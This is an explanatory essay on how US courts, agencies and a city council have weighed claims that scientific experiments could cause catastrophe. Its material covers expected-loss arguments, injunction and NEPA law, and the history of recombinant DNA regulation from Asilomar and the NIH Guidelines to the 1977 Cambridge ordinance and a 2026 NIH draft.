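# How courts and regulators have judged claims that scientific work could cause a catastrophe

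## What a claim of low-probability catastrophe is, and the legal tests it meets

A catastrophe claim is a claim that an activity has a small but real chance of causing mass death or worse. Since the 1970s, scientists and citizens have made such claims about recombinant DNA (genes joined from different organisms), particle colliders, experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and advanced artificial intelligence. The people making them have usually included an expert minority, meaning qualified people who believe a danger is real when most of their field does not. These warnings have gone to laboratory directors, funding agencies, legislatures and judges, and most of the people who had to respond could not check the science themselves.

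Regulators can estimate how often a drug causes a side effect by counting cases, but an accident that has never happened provides no cases to count. The experts who might estimate its probability by reasoning often have a stake in the answer. Johnson (2022), in *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts*, points out that the leading authorities on a frontier experiment tend to be the people running it, or their colleagues. A full safety analysis may also depend on knowledge that the experiment would produce. Johnson, a law professor who wants courts to take such cases, does not treat these ties as proof that an assessment is wrong, but they make agreement within a field weaker evidence for an outsider. Dissenters have interests too. Johnson (2009) remarked in *The Black Hole Case* that the expert witnesses in a doomsday lawsuit will mostly fear either for their careers or for their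 lives.

Societies have learned to build safer bridges and boilers largely by studying the ones that failed. That approach does not work for an irreversible catastrophe, because waiting for an accident to show whether the danger was real might leave nobody to act on the result. But a rule of stopping whenever doubt remains would end frontier research, because its outcomes are unknown in advance.

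### Expected loss, and why people disagree about it

One way to compare a remote disaster with an everyday harm is by expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If one project is certain to kill one person and another has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million, the expected loss is one death in both cases. Someone who had to make many unrelated choices of this kind would have good reason to treat the two alike, because the average toll would be the same over the long run.

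American judges have reasoned this way about negligence since at least 1947, when Judge Learned Hand considered whether a shipping line should have kept an attendant on a moored barge. Under Hand's formula, a precaution is required when its burden is less than the probability of the accident times the loss (B < PL).

The formula is hard to apply to extinction. The averaging argument assumes that somebody survives to face later risks, and L has no agreed value. If L is infinite, any probability above zero, even one in a trillion, gives an infinite expected loss, while a probability of exactly zero gives none. A scientist who reports "no significant risk" could mean a probability of zero or a very small one.

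In his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, Judge Richard Posner put a finite price on catastrophe, using a collider on Long Island as his example. He multiplied $50,000 per life by six billion people, then doubled the product as a rough allowance for future generations. That made $600 trillion, or $500 trillion after discounting to present value. He assumed a one-in-ten-million chance of disaster per year for ten years, so the expected loss was $500 million. The project's estimated benefits exceeded its other costs by only $400 million, which left a net loss of $100 million. Johnson changed two of Posner's guesses, lowering the value of a life to $35,000 and raising the yearly research benefit from $250 million to $350 million, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion for the same project.

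Other ways of pricing the loss move the answer much further. The table applies a one-in-a-million probability to four prices that Johnson discusses.

| Basis of the price | Size of the loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $35,000 per life, discounted | $180 trillion | $180 million |
| $50,000 per life, discounted (Posner) | $500 trillion | $500 million |
| $5 million per life, people now alive | $30 quadrillion | $30 billion |
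| $129,000 per year of life, six billion people for five billion years | $3.87 septillion | $3.87 quintillion |

The $5 million figure comes from the extra pay that workers demand for dangerous jobs. Posner used a far lower figure because he reasoned that people ask disproportionately little for bearing very small risks. Johnson objects that a death is equally bad whatever the odds were beforehand. Posner was measuring what people would pay to avoid a risk, while Johnson was measuring what the deaths would cost if they happened. Johnson reached the enormous figure in the last row without discounting the distant future. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the same stream of lives would be worth about $26 quadrillion. Much of the spread therefore reflects a choice about how heavily to count future people, over which physicists and biologists have no special authority.

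The arithmetic cannot settle whether a project should go ahead, but it can show what a supporter has to believe about the risk. With a net benefit of $400 million and a potential loss of $30 quadrillion, the project is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster over its whole life is below about one in 75 million. Johnson's conclusion that the arithmetic is not very informative therefore seems too strong. Confirming that the chance is that small is a separate difficulty because of model error, the chance that the argument behind a risk estimate is itself wrong.

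### Three questions in one dispute

People arguing about catastrophe claims tend to mix up three questions: whether the danger is real, who has the burden of proof, and who decides. Scientific evidence helps answer the first. The burden of proof matters most when that evidence is thin, because the side that bears it loses if nobody can prove anything. The decision may belong to the agency that funds the work, a judge, a legislature or the scientific field itself.

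People can easily mistake a ruling on one of these questions for a ruling on another. A judge who dismisses a lawsuit because the plaintiff had no right to bring it has not ruled on whether the experiment is safe, though its supporters may say the court vindicated them. A legislature that bans a kind of research may have decided only to stop leaving the choice to scientists. Most of the legal tools below concern who must show the danger or who decides whether the work can proceed.

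### Standing and the preliminary injunction

To bring a case in US federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, which requires a credible injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court added that the injury must be actual or imminent, not conjectural. A tiny chance of an enormous harm does not easily meet that requirement. Federal appeals courts have differed over how far an increased risk counts as a present injury, so standing can depend on whether a judge describes the harm as the plaintiff's current exposure to danger or as a disaster that may never happen.

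A plaintiff with standing will usually want an injunction, a court order to stop an activity or not to begin it. Trials can take years, so the dispute is often about a preliminary injunction, which a judge can grant at the start of a case to last until the trial is over. The Supreme Court restated the test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), a case about the effect of naval sonar on whales and dolphins. Plaintiffs must establish that they are likely to win on the merits, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors them, and that an injunction is in the public interest. The lower courts had thought a "possibility" of irreparable harm was enough if the plaintiff's legal case was strong. The Supreme Court called that too lenient and held that the harm must be likely.

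Taken literally, this would defeat most catastrophe claims, because the people making them usually concede that the harm is improbable. Some appeals courts had used a looser formula, under which a plaintiff could win by raising serious questions and showing that the hardships tipped sharply in the plaintiff's favor. Johnson applied that formula to a doomsday case and found that it favors the plaintiff too much. The end of humanity outweighs any delay to an experiment, so every such plaintiff wins on hardship. The case then depends on whether the questions are serious, which is hard for a judge to decide when the hearing may have to take place ten days after the defendant gets notice.

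Justice Ginsburg, dissenting in *Winter*, defended a sliding scale on which a very strong legal case can make up for a less certain harm. This would help a plaintiff who could show that an agency had plainly broken the law more than it would help a plaintiff whose only strong point was the size of the disaster. The majority left a little room for claims about new activities. It considered it relevant that the Navy had trained with sonar in those waters for 40 years and was not starting "a new type of activity with completely unknown effects on the environment", but it did not say how it would rule if an activity were new.

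### NEPA and deference to agencies

The plaintiffs in *Winter* had sued under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a US law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. An agency can start with an environmental assessment, which is shorter than a full environmental impact statement, though the Navy's assessment ran to 293 pages. If the assessment supports a finding that the effects will not be significant, the agency may stop there. Otherwise it must prepare the full statement. Agencies must also disclose scientific uncertainty in their impact statements, as Environmental Law Reporter (1983) noted, and NEPA's regulations came to include a rule on low-probability disasters.

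NEPA governs only procedure. An agency that has taken a hard look at the consequences may go ahead with a harmful project, and a plaintiff who proves that the agency failed to do so mainly wins the right to a better environmental review. In the sonar case, the Supreme Court saw no basis for halting the training while the Navy wrote an impact statement, given the asserted threat to national security. NEPA also does not apply to a private laboratory or company unless the work depends on federal money or a federal permit.

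When judges examine an agency's study, they apply deference, the practice of accepting an agency's scientific judgment if the agency reached it properly. The leading case is *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1983), decided 8–0 in an opinion by Justice O'Connor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release nothing into the environment, though it admitted that this was uncertain. The Court upheld the rule, reasoning that judges should defer most when an agency is making predictions within its expertise at the limits of scientific knowledge. Adler (2021) writes in *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny* that deference is arguably at its peak on such matters.

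That principle has grown stronger in NEPA cases. Although the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to stop deferring to agencies about what ambiguous statutes mean, it held a year later, in a case about a railway in Utah, that agencies deserve "substantial deference" on the scope and content of an impact statement. Petersen, Hill and colleagues (2025), of the firm Holland & Knight, describe the later ruling as an effort to reiterate and clarify the courts' role, while Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the justices announced entirely new standards. On either reading, a plaintiff who says that an agency's scientists have underrated a remote disaster now has a harder case to make.

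The usual reason for deferring to an agency is that it knows more than the judge and is neutral. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission fit that description fairly well, since it was regulating plants that other people ran. An agency that builds or funds an experiment still knows more than the judge, but the case for its neutrality is much weaker because it is judging its own project. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), another of Johnson's articles, finds a "curious absence" of legal constraints on such agencies, which US law leaves to decide for themselves whether the risk of their own research is acceptable.

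### Screening the experts

A court that reaches the science will rely on expert witnesses, whom the judge screens first. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a federal judge considers, among other things, whether the expert's theory can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, and whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. General acceptance was once the sole test, so *Daubert* in principle gives experts with minority views a better chance of being heard.

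Johnson thinks all three factors fail in a doomsday case. The decisive test of a theory of planetary destruction is the experiment that the plaintiff wants to stop. Peer review makes a paper more likely to be right, but a judge cannot use it to decide which of two conflicting papers is right. Relying on general acceptance is circular, because the plaintiff's complaint is that the field has misjudged its own risk. The circularity argument is persuasive up to a point, but if courts gave no weight to a field's agreement, a lone objector would count as much as everyone else who had studied the matter. Johnson himself warns that courts could become tools for frivolous challenges.

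Johnson's solution, set out most fully in the 2022 article, is for judges to examine the people who assessed the risk instead of the physics or biology. Judges would ask how independent the reviewers were, whether the safety case rests on untested assumptions, and whether there are signs of careless work, credulity or fraud. They have long experience with such questions. Johnson accepts that the method is limited, because a poor safety review does not make the activity dangerous.

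### The burden of proof and the precautionary principle

In an American civil suit, the plaintiff normally bears the burden of proof, and anyone seeking a preliminary injunction must clearly show that they are entitled to it. A drug company, by contrast, must satisfy the regulator that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. The same weak evidence of a hazard could therefore keep a medicine off the market but fail to delay an experiment. Under German law, everyone must bear residual risk, which is the uncertainty that lies beyond the threshold of "practical reason".

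The precautionary principle is the best-known proposal for shifting the burden of proof. Governments adopted a mild form of it in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This lets regulators act early without requiring anyone to prove safety. Stronger versions require whoever proposes an activity to prove that it is safe. Under the European Union's treaties, the principle is a basis of environmental policy, whereas US law has no such general rule.

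Critics of the strong version of the precautionary principle, such as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, object that it forbids everything, since giving up a vaccine or a power source is also dangerous. Defenders can answer by limiting the principle to harms that are both catastrophic and irreversible, but they must still decide how much support an objector has to offer before the burden of proof shifts. If a bare assertion were enough, anyone could halt any experiment, because nobody can prove that a disaster is strictly impossible. So even a precautionary system needs to require whoever raises a danger to give a coherent, checkable account of how it would happen.

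## Recombinant DNA: how scientists and the NIH wrote the safety rules, 1973 to 2026

The scientists who first warned about recombinant DNA could describe how an accident might happen, but they had no data on how likely one was. Many of them were doing recombinant DNA experiments themselves. Between 1973 and 1976 they persuaded their colleagues to pause part of the work, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, wrote rules for the rest. Those rules, much amended, still apply in 2026, though NIH has drafted a replacement.

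To make recombinant DNA, a researcher cuts the DNA of two organisms with enzymes that leave ends that can be joined. One piece, the vector, comes from a virus or a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies separately from its chromosome. The vector carries the other piece, the foreign DNA, into a host cell, which copies both whenever it divides. By 1974 researchers had put DNA from toads and fruit flies into *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), the usual host.

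### From a private warning to a moratorium

The first alarm was over the work of Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, who in the early 1970s was working on recombinants containing DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in newborn laboratory animals. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor, a research laboratory in New York, worried that the tumor genes could get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut as well as in laboratories. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg had not planned to put his molecules into bacteria. He held off anyway because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe.

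By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put a plasmid carrying resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline into *E. coli*, where it copied itself and made the bacteria resistant. That June, scientists at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a research meeting in New Hampshire, voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. The co-chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), warned in their letter that researchers might eventually create new kinds of viruses with unpredictable effects, and asked for a committee to study the problem. The academy turned to Berg. By then other scientists were asking for plasmids to do the kind of tumor-virus experiment he had given up, and Berg told Time, for its article *Doomsday*, that he was "really shocked".

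In July 1974, Berg's committee published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxin genes. The other would join DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as a plasmid. Because *E. coli* exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease, the new DNA might spread widely, and viral genes might raise the incidence of cancer. Because many animal cells contain sequences also found in tumor viruses, the committee asked for care, but not a halt, in experiments with ordinary animal DNA.

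The eleven signatories, who included Boyer and Cohen, admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that their moratorium would delay worthwhile science. It had no legal force, and many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine reports that everyone observed it. It was easier to observe than a general ban because it covered only two types of experiment and an international meeting was planned for early the following year as the next step.

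### Asilomar, February 1975

About 150 people met at the Asilomar Conference Center in California, including 52 scientists from abroad, 16 journalists and four lawyers. Three working groups had prepared assessments of plasmids, animal viruses and the DNA of higher organisms, as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts. Most participants agreed that the research should resume under safeguards.

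The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), set out the organizers' central principle that containment should match the estimated risk. They sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk. They conceded that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first", so they recommended starting with high protection and adjusting it as knowledge improved. They thought a few experiments were too dangerous for any available laboratory, including work with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and with toxin genes.

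Their most useful new idea was to use strains of bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory, so that an escape would matter much less. The conference's approach relied on risk estimates, but nobody yet had good ones. Berg and colleagues acknowledged that little was known about how laboratory bacteria fared in the outside world, and even less about whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them. Molecular biologists did not usually study such questions and would need help from specialists in infection and ecology.

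### How the Guidelines assigned a level of containment

An NIH advisory committee met immediately after Asilomar and adopted the conference's recommendations as interim rules. The committee then received many letters criticizing its first full draft, most of them for being too lax. In December 1975 it compared three versions line by line and voted on each item. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, held a public hearing in February 1976 and issued the final Guidelines on June 23.

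The NIH rules combined two kinds of barrier. One was physical containment, which had four levels. P1 was standard microbiological practice, and P2 added modest precautions, such as avoiding airborne droplets. P3 kept the room at lower air pressure than the rest of the building so that air would flow inward. P4 required the airlocks, protective clothing and exit showers that laboratories use for the most dangerous pathogens.

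Biological containment had three levels, EK1 to EK3. EK1 combined *E. coli* K-12, a standard laboratory strain that does not usually settle in a healthy bowel, with a vector that was unlikely to spread. An EK2 system had to be so weakened that the foreign DNA would survive outside special laboratory conditions at a rate of no more than one in 100 million. EK3 required tests in animals, including humans or other primates, to confirm that result. By January 1977, NIH had certified a few EK2 systems, but nobody had submitted an EK3 system, according to *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977).

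Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist on the committee, proposed testing the risk in three parts: whether an organism would escape, whether it would survive outside, and whether it would then do harm. In modern notation,

P(accident) = P(escape) × P(survival, given escape) × P(harm, given survival).

Physical containment reduces the first factor, and biological containment reduces the second. The third depends on what the foreign DNA does, which was the hardest to estimate, so the committee ranked experiments by the source and purity of the DNA instead. The table gives some of the levels for "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher cuts up an organism's entire DNA and puts the mixed fragments into K-12.

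| Source of the foreign DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Primates | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Other mammals | P3 with EK2 |
| Birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Plants | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

A researcher running a shotgun experiment with chicken DNA would therefore have needed a P3 laboratory and an EK2 strain, because the mixture might contain unknown genes and warm-blooded animals were thought more likely than other sources to carry hidden viruses that could infect people. If the researcher first purified one fragment until it made up 99 percent of the DNA, and had evidence that it contained no harmful genes, either barrier could drop by one step, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. A researcher who started with the mixture but later isolated a clone (a population of identical cells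 carrying one fragment) and showed it to be harmless could then use P2 with EK1. The same experiment with monkey DNA would have had to start in one of the country's few P4 facilities, since no EK3 system existed.

The researcher made the initial estimate of the hazard and was primarily responsible for following the rules. A local committee could certify the facilities, NIH's grant reviewers checked the researcher's estimate, and unresolved disagreements could go to the advisory committee. The containment levels were rankings and were not based on estimates of how often a P3 laboratory would leak or how much harm a leak would do.

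The Guidelines ruled out six kinds of experiment, at least for the time being:

- using DNA from the more dangerous human pathogens or from tumor viruses of moderate risk;
- deliberately cloning genes for very potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin;
- making plant diseases more virulent or able to infect more species;
- releasing recombinant organisms into the environment;
- giving microbes drug resistance that they do not acquire naturally, if that could make a useful drug ineffective;
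- growing more than ten liters of a culture known to make a harmful product, unless the committee approved an exception.

Singer acknowledged that a P4 laboratory and a well-weakened strain might contain even the most dangerous of these organisms. The committee deferred the experiments because a failure could do so much damage, in effect reasoning from expected loss without calculating it.

The Guidelines initially bound only research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies then agreed to apply them to their own grantees (Congressional Research Service, 1982), but the government could only ask private companies to comply. The Guidelines were not law, and the main penalty for violating them was the loss of federal money. Bills to regulate the research failed in Congress.

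NIH treated releasing the Guidelines as an action that required environmental review under NEPA, but published its draft review more than two months after the release. Fredrickson reasoned that delaying the Guidelines until the review was done would make dangerous organisms more likely to escape. In its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement*, NIH (1976) called the hazards speculative, but held that even a very improbable event must count as an environmental impact if it could cause severe injury. That threshold was much lower than the "likely" harm that US courts later required for a preliminary injunction.

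### Sinsheimer, Chargaff and the burden of proof

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group founded by atomic scientists, distinguished three schools of thought among biologists in its FAS Public Interest Report, *Promise and Hazards of Recombinant DNA Research* (1976). Some biologists thought the danger was exaggerated and accepted the rules only to avoid worse ones. Others thought it was speculative but manageable. A third group thought it was real, and was particularly troubled that researchers had chosen a bacterium that can live in people.

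Robert Sinsheimer, who chaired the biology division at the California Institute of Technology, made the most detailed case for the third group. Bacteria and higher organisms share a genetic code but use different signals to switch genes on and off, and they do not appear to exchange genes in nature. Sinsheimer feared that putting the signals of higher organisms into bacteria would break down this separation. Viruses that infect only bacteria might, for instance, become able to infect the cells of animals or plants. He thought a mistake would be irreversible because an escaped organism reproduces, whereas a government can take a chemical such as DDT off the market. He wanted researchers to use microbes not associated with people or animals.

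The best record of the exchange is a *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules* annotated with comments, apparently from the February 1976 hearing. David Baltimore, a virologist who had signed the Berg letter, replied that DNA had been recombining in nature for eons, so the rules should focus on particular dangerous genes. Sinsheimer answered that laboratories would create dangerous combinations many orders of magnitude more often than nature did. Neither man had good data. NIH observed that gut bacteria are constantly exposed to DNA from dead animal cells, but it did not know how often they took up and kept that DNA.

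Berg objected on practical grounds to replacing *E. coli* as the host. He argued that scientists knew it better than any other organism, which made it the best candidate for deliberate weakening, and that people could invent equally alarming stories about any replacement. His argument was strong as long as the weakened strain did not transfer its genes, but a bacterium might pass its plasmid to a hardier relative before it died.

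NIH also argued from evolution that bacteria carrying foreign genes should grow more slowly and lose out to their competitors, because such genes are usually a burden. In its example, a new organism makes up 90 percent of a population but grows 10 percent more slowly than its natural counterpart. After 207 generations, or between eight and nine days at one hour per generation, it has fallen to one in a million. The result depends on the assumed handicap, and NIH acknowledged that a gene for antibiotic resistance would instead help bacteria wherever people use the antibiotic. The argument therefore did not resolve concerns about antibiotic resistance, which was one of the original fears.

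Erwin Chargaff, the biochemist whose measurements of DNA had helped Watson and Crick find its structure, objected more fundamentally. In a 1976 letter to *Science*, he warned of the frightening irreversibility of the experiments. According to Migneco (2015), Chargaff thought scientists had mistreated two nuclei, the atom's and the cell's, and had crossed a boundary they should have respected. Irreversibility was a serious reason to demand more evidence before going ahead, but the forbidden boundary was a moral position that no test of *E. coli* could confirm or refute. Sinsheimer came closer to meeting the duty of substantiation because he named a mechanism that biologists could investigate.

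The philosopher Daniel Callahan leaned toward putting the burden of proof on the scientists and giving the "worriers" the benefit of the doubt, since everyone had a duty to do no harm but no duty to do the research. He still found the proposed rules reasonable. *Gene Implantation*, an article from the activist group Science for the People, asked for five or ten years of slower research, arguing that the benefits would be worth just as much if they came later. That is untrue for patients who would die or go untreated in the meantime, though it is a fair reply to researchers mainly worried about being first.

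The critics got a hearing but had little say in the decision. The advisory committee consisted almost entirely of biologists and physicians, with one member from a school of public affairs. One of the biologists, David Hogness, had signed the Berg letter and was working with recombinant DNA. Relations were sometimes sharp. According to the National Library of Medicine, Singer criticized Sinsheimer in January 1977 for calling the rules inadequate while allowing what she considered recombinant DNA work in his own laboratory. Even if she was right, his inconsistency did not weaken his biological argument.

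### The evidence for relaxing the rules

The Guidelines provided for annual review and allowed containment to be lowered only on substantial evidence. This put the initial burden of proof on researchers and gave them a way to meet it. At the 1976 hearing, Philip Handler, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, had urged NIH to do the most worrying experiments itself, under maximum containment, so that the argument could be based on results.

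In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease and gut bacteria met with molecular biologists at Falmouth, Massachusetts. Their chairman, the physician Sherwood Gorbach, reported unanimous agreement that inserting DNA could not turn E. coli K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. To cause an epidemic, a bacterium has to colonize people, resist their defenses, damage them and spread to others. K-12 had lost much of this ability over decades in laboratories, and a single inserted gene would not restore it. The conclusion left open whether K-12 could pass its plasmid to a wild strain that could already colonize people, and some scientists at the meeting wanted more research on that.

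After a lawsuit failed to stop them, NIH virologists Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin ran the kind of test that Handler had suggested. They chose polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice and causes tumors in newborn rodents but does not appear to infect people. The Guidelines put cloning an animal virus in the same strict class as shotgun work with primate DNA. In a P4 laboratory, they and their colleagues inserted polyoma DNA into weakened K-12, gave the live bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection, and checked the mice for signs of polyoma infection.

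The bacteria carrying the plasmids did not infect the mice, probably because of how polyoma DNA is cloned. The DNA is a closed ring that must be cut open to splice it into the vector, and a single copy cannot start an infection until it is cut out again and its ends are rejoined. When the team used a virus of bacteria as the vector and gave it two copies of the polyoma DNA end to end, the purified material could infect mice, because recombination between the two copies can restore an intact ring. It did so far less efficiently than polyoma itself.

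Supporters took the experiments, published in 1979, as strong evidence of safety. Critics pointed to the double copies as proof that cloning could create a new route of infection, however inefficient. Both readings had some merit. The team tested one of the original fears directly, using a sensitive animal and a virus known to be infectious, and found that putting the virus into K-12 made it much less dangerous. But they tested only one virus in one species, so their results could not show whether bacteria making a hormone or a toxin would be harmful, or how often plasmids moved into wild gut bacteria.

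NIH had already begun to relax the rules. Its December 1978 revision, issued before the polyoma results were in print, exempted some experiments and lowered the containment required for many others. Further revisions moved most work with K-12 to the lowest containment level or exempted it from the Guidelines. The National Library of Medicine attributes the changes to growing experience, which showed that the dangers were minimal, as many scientists had expected. Decades of routine use without an epidemic are better evidence of safety than anything available in 1978, at least for K-12 and the ordinary genes that researchers put into it. They are much weaker evidence about the pathogens and toxins that the 1976 rules had kept out of the laboratory.

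### What Asilomar left out

Scientists often cite Asilomar as a model of self-regulation, but its fiftieth anniversary in 2025 renewed attention to who was missing. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) looks at three prominent absentees. One was Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons. Cobb thinks he would have improved the discussion of that threat. The gap is more striking because the treaty banning biological weapons came into force on March 26, 1975, a month after the conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*).

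Containment protects against accidents, but not against a government that wants a dangerous organism. The Soviet Union belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention but ran a large secret weapons program that used genetic engineering. Inviting different people to Asilomar probably would not have prevented this. The omission of deliberate misuse was also temporary in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists compared the threat to that of nuclear weapons in 1976, and NIH gave the subject a heading in its environmental review.

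Ethical questions were left out for longer. In the early 1970s people had mostly debated whether scientists should alter human beings. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debates in Germany and the United States, attention moved to escaped microbes and the regulation of laboratories between about 1975 and 1977. Containment levels cannot answer moral and political questions. Just before the conference, Kenneth Quade, a citizen of Pembine, Wisconsin, wrote to Berg to remind him that scientists and ethicists had asked for a public discussion of those questions.

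The organizers had a reason to keep the agenda narrow. *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, quotes Berg's later explanation that scientists "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". This makes the process look more self-interested than it does in the usual story, although it does not make the safety rules any worse. Limiting the agenda to accidents probably helped 150 people agree in four days. It also meant that scientists had decided which questions counted before the wider public took part. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, soon held its own review.

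### The 2026 draft policy

The Guidelines long outlasted the fears that produced them. NIH proposed removing the national advisory committee from the Guidelines (NIH, 2018) and did so the following year, but local Institutional Biosafety Committees continued to review experiments. Because the rules still applied to a technique, a harmless engineered bacterium could require more paperwork than a dangerous natural one. Singer and Soll had seen this problem in 1973, when they suggested that the academy might also look at the risks of growing ordinary animal viruses in large quantities.

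NIH began work on a replacement for the rules in September 2025 and published a draft on August 19, 2026. The NIH *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend oversight to laboratory research with "biohazards" that pose a known or potential risk to human health. These include natural microbes that cause human disease, genetically modified cells and organisms other than plants, and toxins. An institution that accepts any NIH money would have to apply the policy to all such research, whoever pays for it.

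The draft would tighten some rules and loosen others. NIH (2026) explains in a table of changes that institutions would have to post all their incident reports on a public website, including minor ones that they need not send to NIH. Biosafety committees could delegate approval of certain lower-risk experiments to one member, which the current rules forbid. NIH must now approve any reduction in containment, but under the draft it would decide only on initial requests involving the two most dangerous of the four risk groups, and local committees would handle the rest.

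Under the draft, a laboratory at an institution with no NIH funding could still choose whether to comply, which was the main weakness of the 1976 rules. Biosafety Now, an advocacy group, had asked for legally binding rules that apply to everyone, according to NIH's *Biosafety Now Summary* (2026). Campus safety professionals raised the opposite concern, that smaller institutions lack the resources to adjust to a wider scope, according to NIH's *CSHEMA Summary* (2026). The draft is separate from the 2026 federal ban on funding the most dangerous gain-of-function research.

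The comment period closed on October 19, 2026, and NIH had not published a final policy by early December. The new rules would take effect six months after final publication, so the existing Guidelines will stay in force until at least the middle of 2027.

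## Recombinant DNA before a city council and the courts, 1976 to 1985

The NIH Guidelines gave people who lived near a laboratory almost no say in its work, so opponents of recombinant DNA research took their objections elsewhere. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, they went to the city council, which could make local law. In other places they sued in federal court under NEPA, losing a case in 1978 and winning two in 1985.

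### The Cambridge moratorium and its review board

In June 1976, as NIH was about to issue its rules, Cambridge residents learned that Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory. The city council held hearings before overflow crowds on June 23 and July 7. Mayor Alfred Vellucci told Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because he and most people in the room were laypeople, according to the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976). On July 7, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on work that needed P3 or P4 containment, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*.

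The council also asked for a review board, and the city manager, James Sullivan, chose residents with no stake in the research to sit on it. In the City of Cambridge's letter on the board (1976), he explained why he had rejected two common designs. He thought a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens would turn into a contest for the neutral votes. He thought a panel of biologists would be no better, because the dispute had started among scientists and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views.

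The board's members included an infectious disease physician, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a nun from a Catholic hospital, two former city councillors and Sheldon Krimsky, a university teacher. None had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day. The health commissioner, who was supposed to lead the board, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. That left eight voting members under Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor.

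The board heard 75 hours of testimony over about four months. *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) lists NIH officials, prominent supporters of the research, laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People among the witnesses. The board worked much like a jury, hearing arguments from both sides. According to Cambridge Day, the scientists who favored the research presented the more polished case, and the existing data supported it.

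In December 1976 the board unanimously recommended allowing P3 work under the NIH rules and some stricter ones of its own. According to a press report, *One city's concern*, the board had concluded that nobody properly knew the risks or the benefits. It also wrote in its report that decisions about hazardous research "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment". Krimsky wrote afterward that many assurances of safety had relied on analogy, evolutionary theory and "extravagant extrapolations from a narrow data base".

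Park and Thacher took the board as proof that non-experts can judge experts. They were writing in Science for the People's magazine, and Krimsky was praising his own board, so the views of two Harvard scientists are better evidence. Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that George Wald, who opposed the research, and Matthew Meselson, who supported it, were both impressed by the board's work. Park and Thacher doubted that other cities could count on repeating the board's success. It had depended on a city manager willing to appoint independent people and on local scientists willing to contradict Harvard and NIH in public.

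### The 1977 ordinance and the failure of the federal bills

On February 7, 1977, the council voted 9–0 to turn the recommendations into law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required every recombinant DNA experiment in the city to follow the NIH Guidelines, whoever paid for it. The fine for a violation was $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory. A new city committee would review all proposals and inspect the sites.

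The main technical change was that any P3 experiment also had to use an EK2 system, the weakened kind of bacteria. A researcher with a purified fragment of chicken DNA, for example, could no longer choose P3 with EK1. The city banned anything that NIH considered more hazardous than P3 with EK2, which ruled out shotgun experiments with monkey DNA. If NIH later relaxed the containment requirements for an experiment, the city committee still had to approve the change.

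Meselson thought the EK2 requirement was excessive because the board's rules would have been safe enough for P4 experiments. Hayes replied that NIH might later move some P4 experiments down to P3, and that the extra precaution was little burden to researchers. Neither could cite a measured rate of escape. However, the ordinance required laboratories to collect some relevant data. They had to try to detect whether their bacteria were surviving in workers' bodies, including their intestines, and to report any unusual illnesses.

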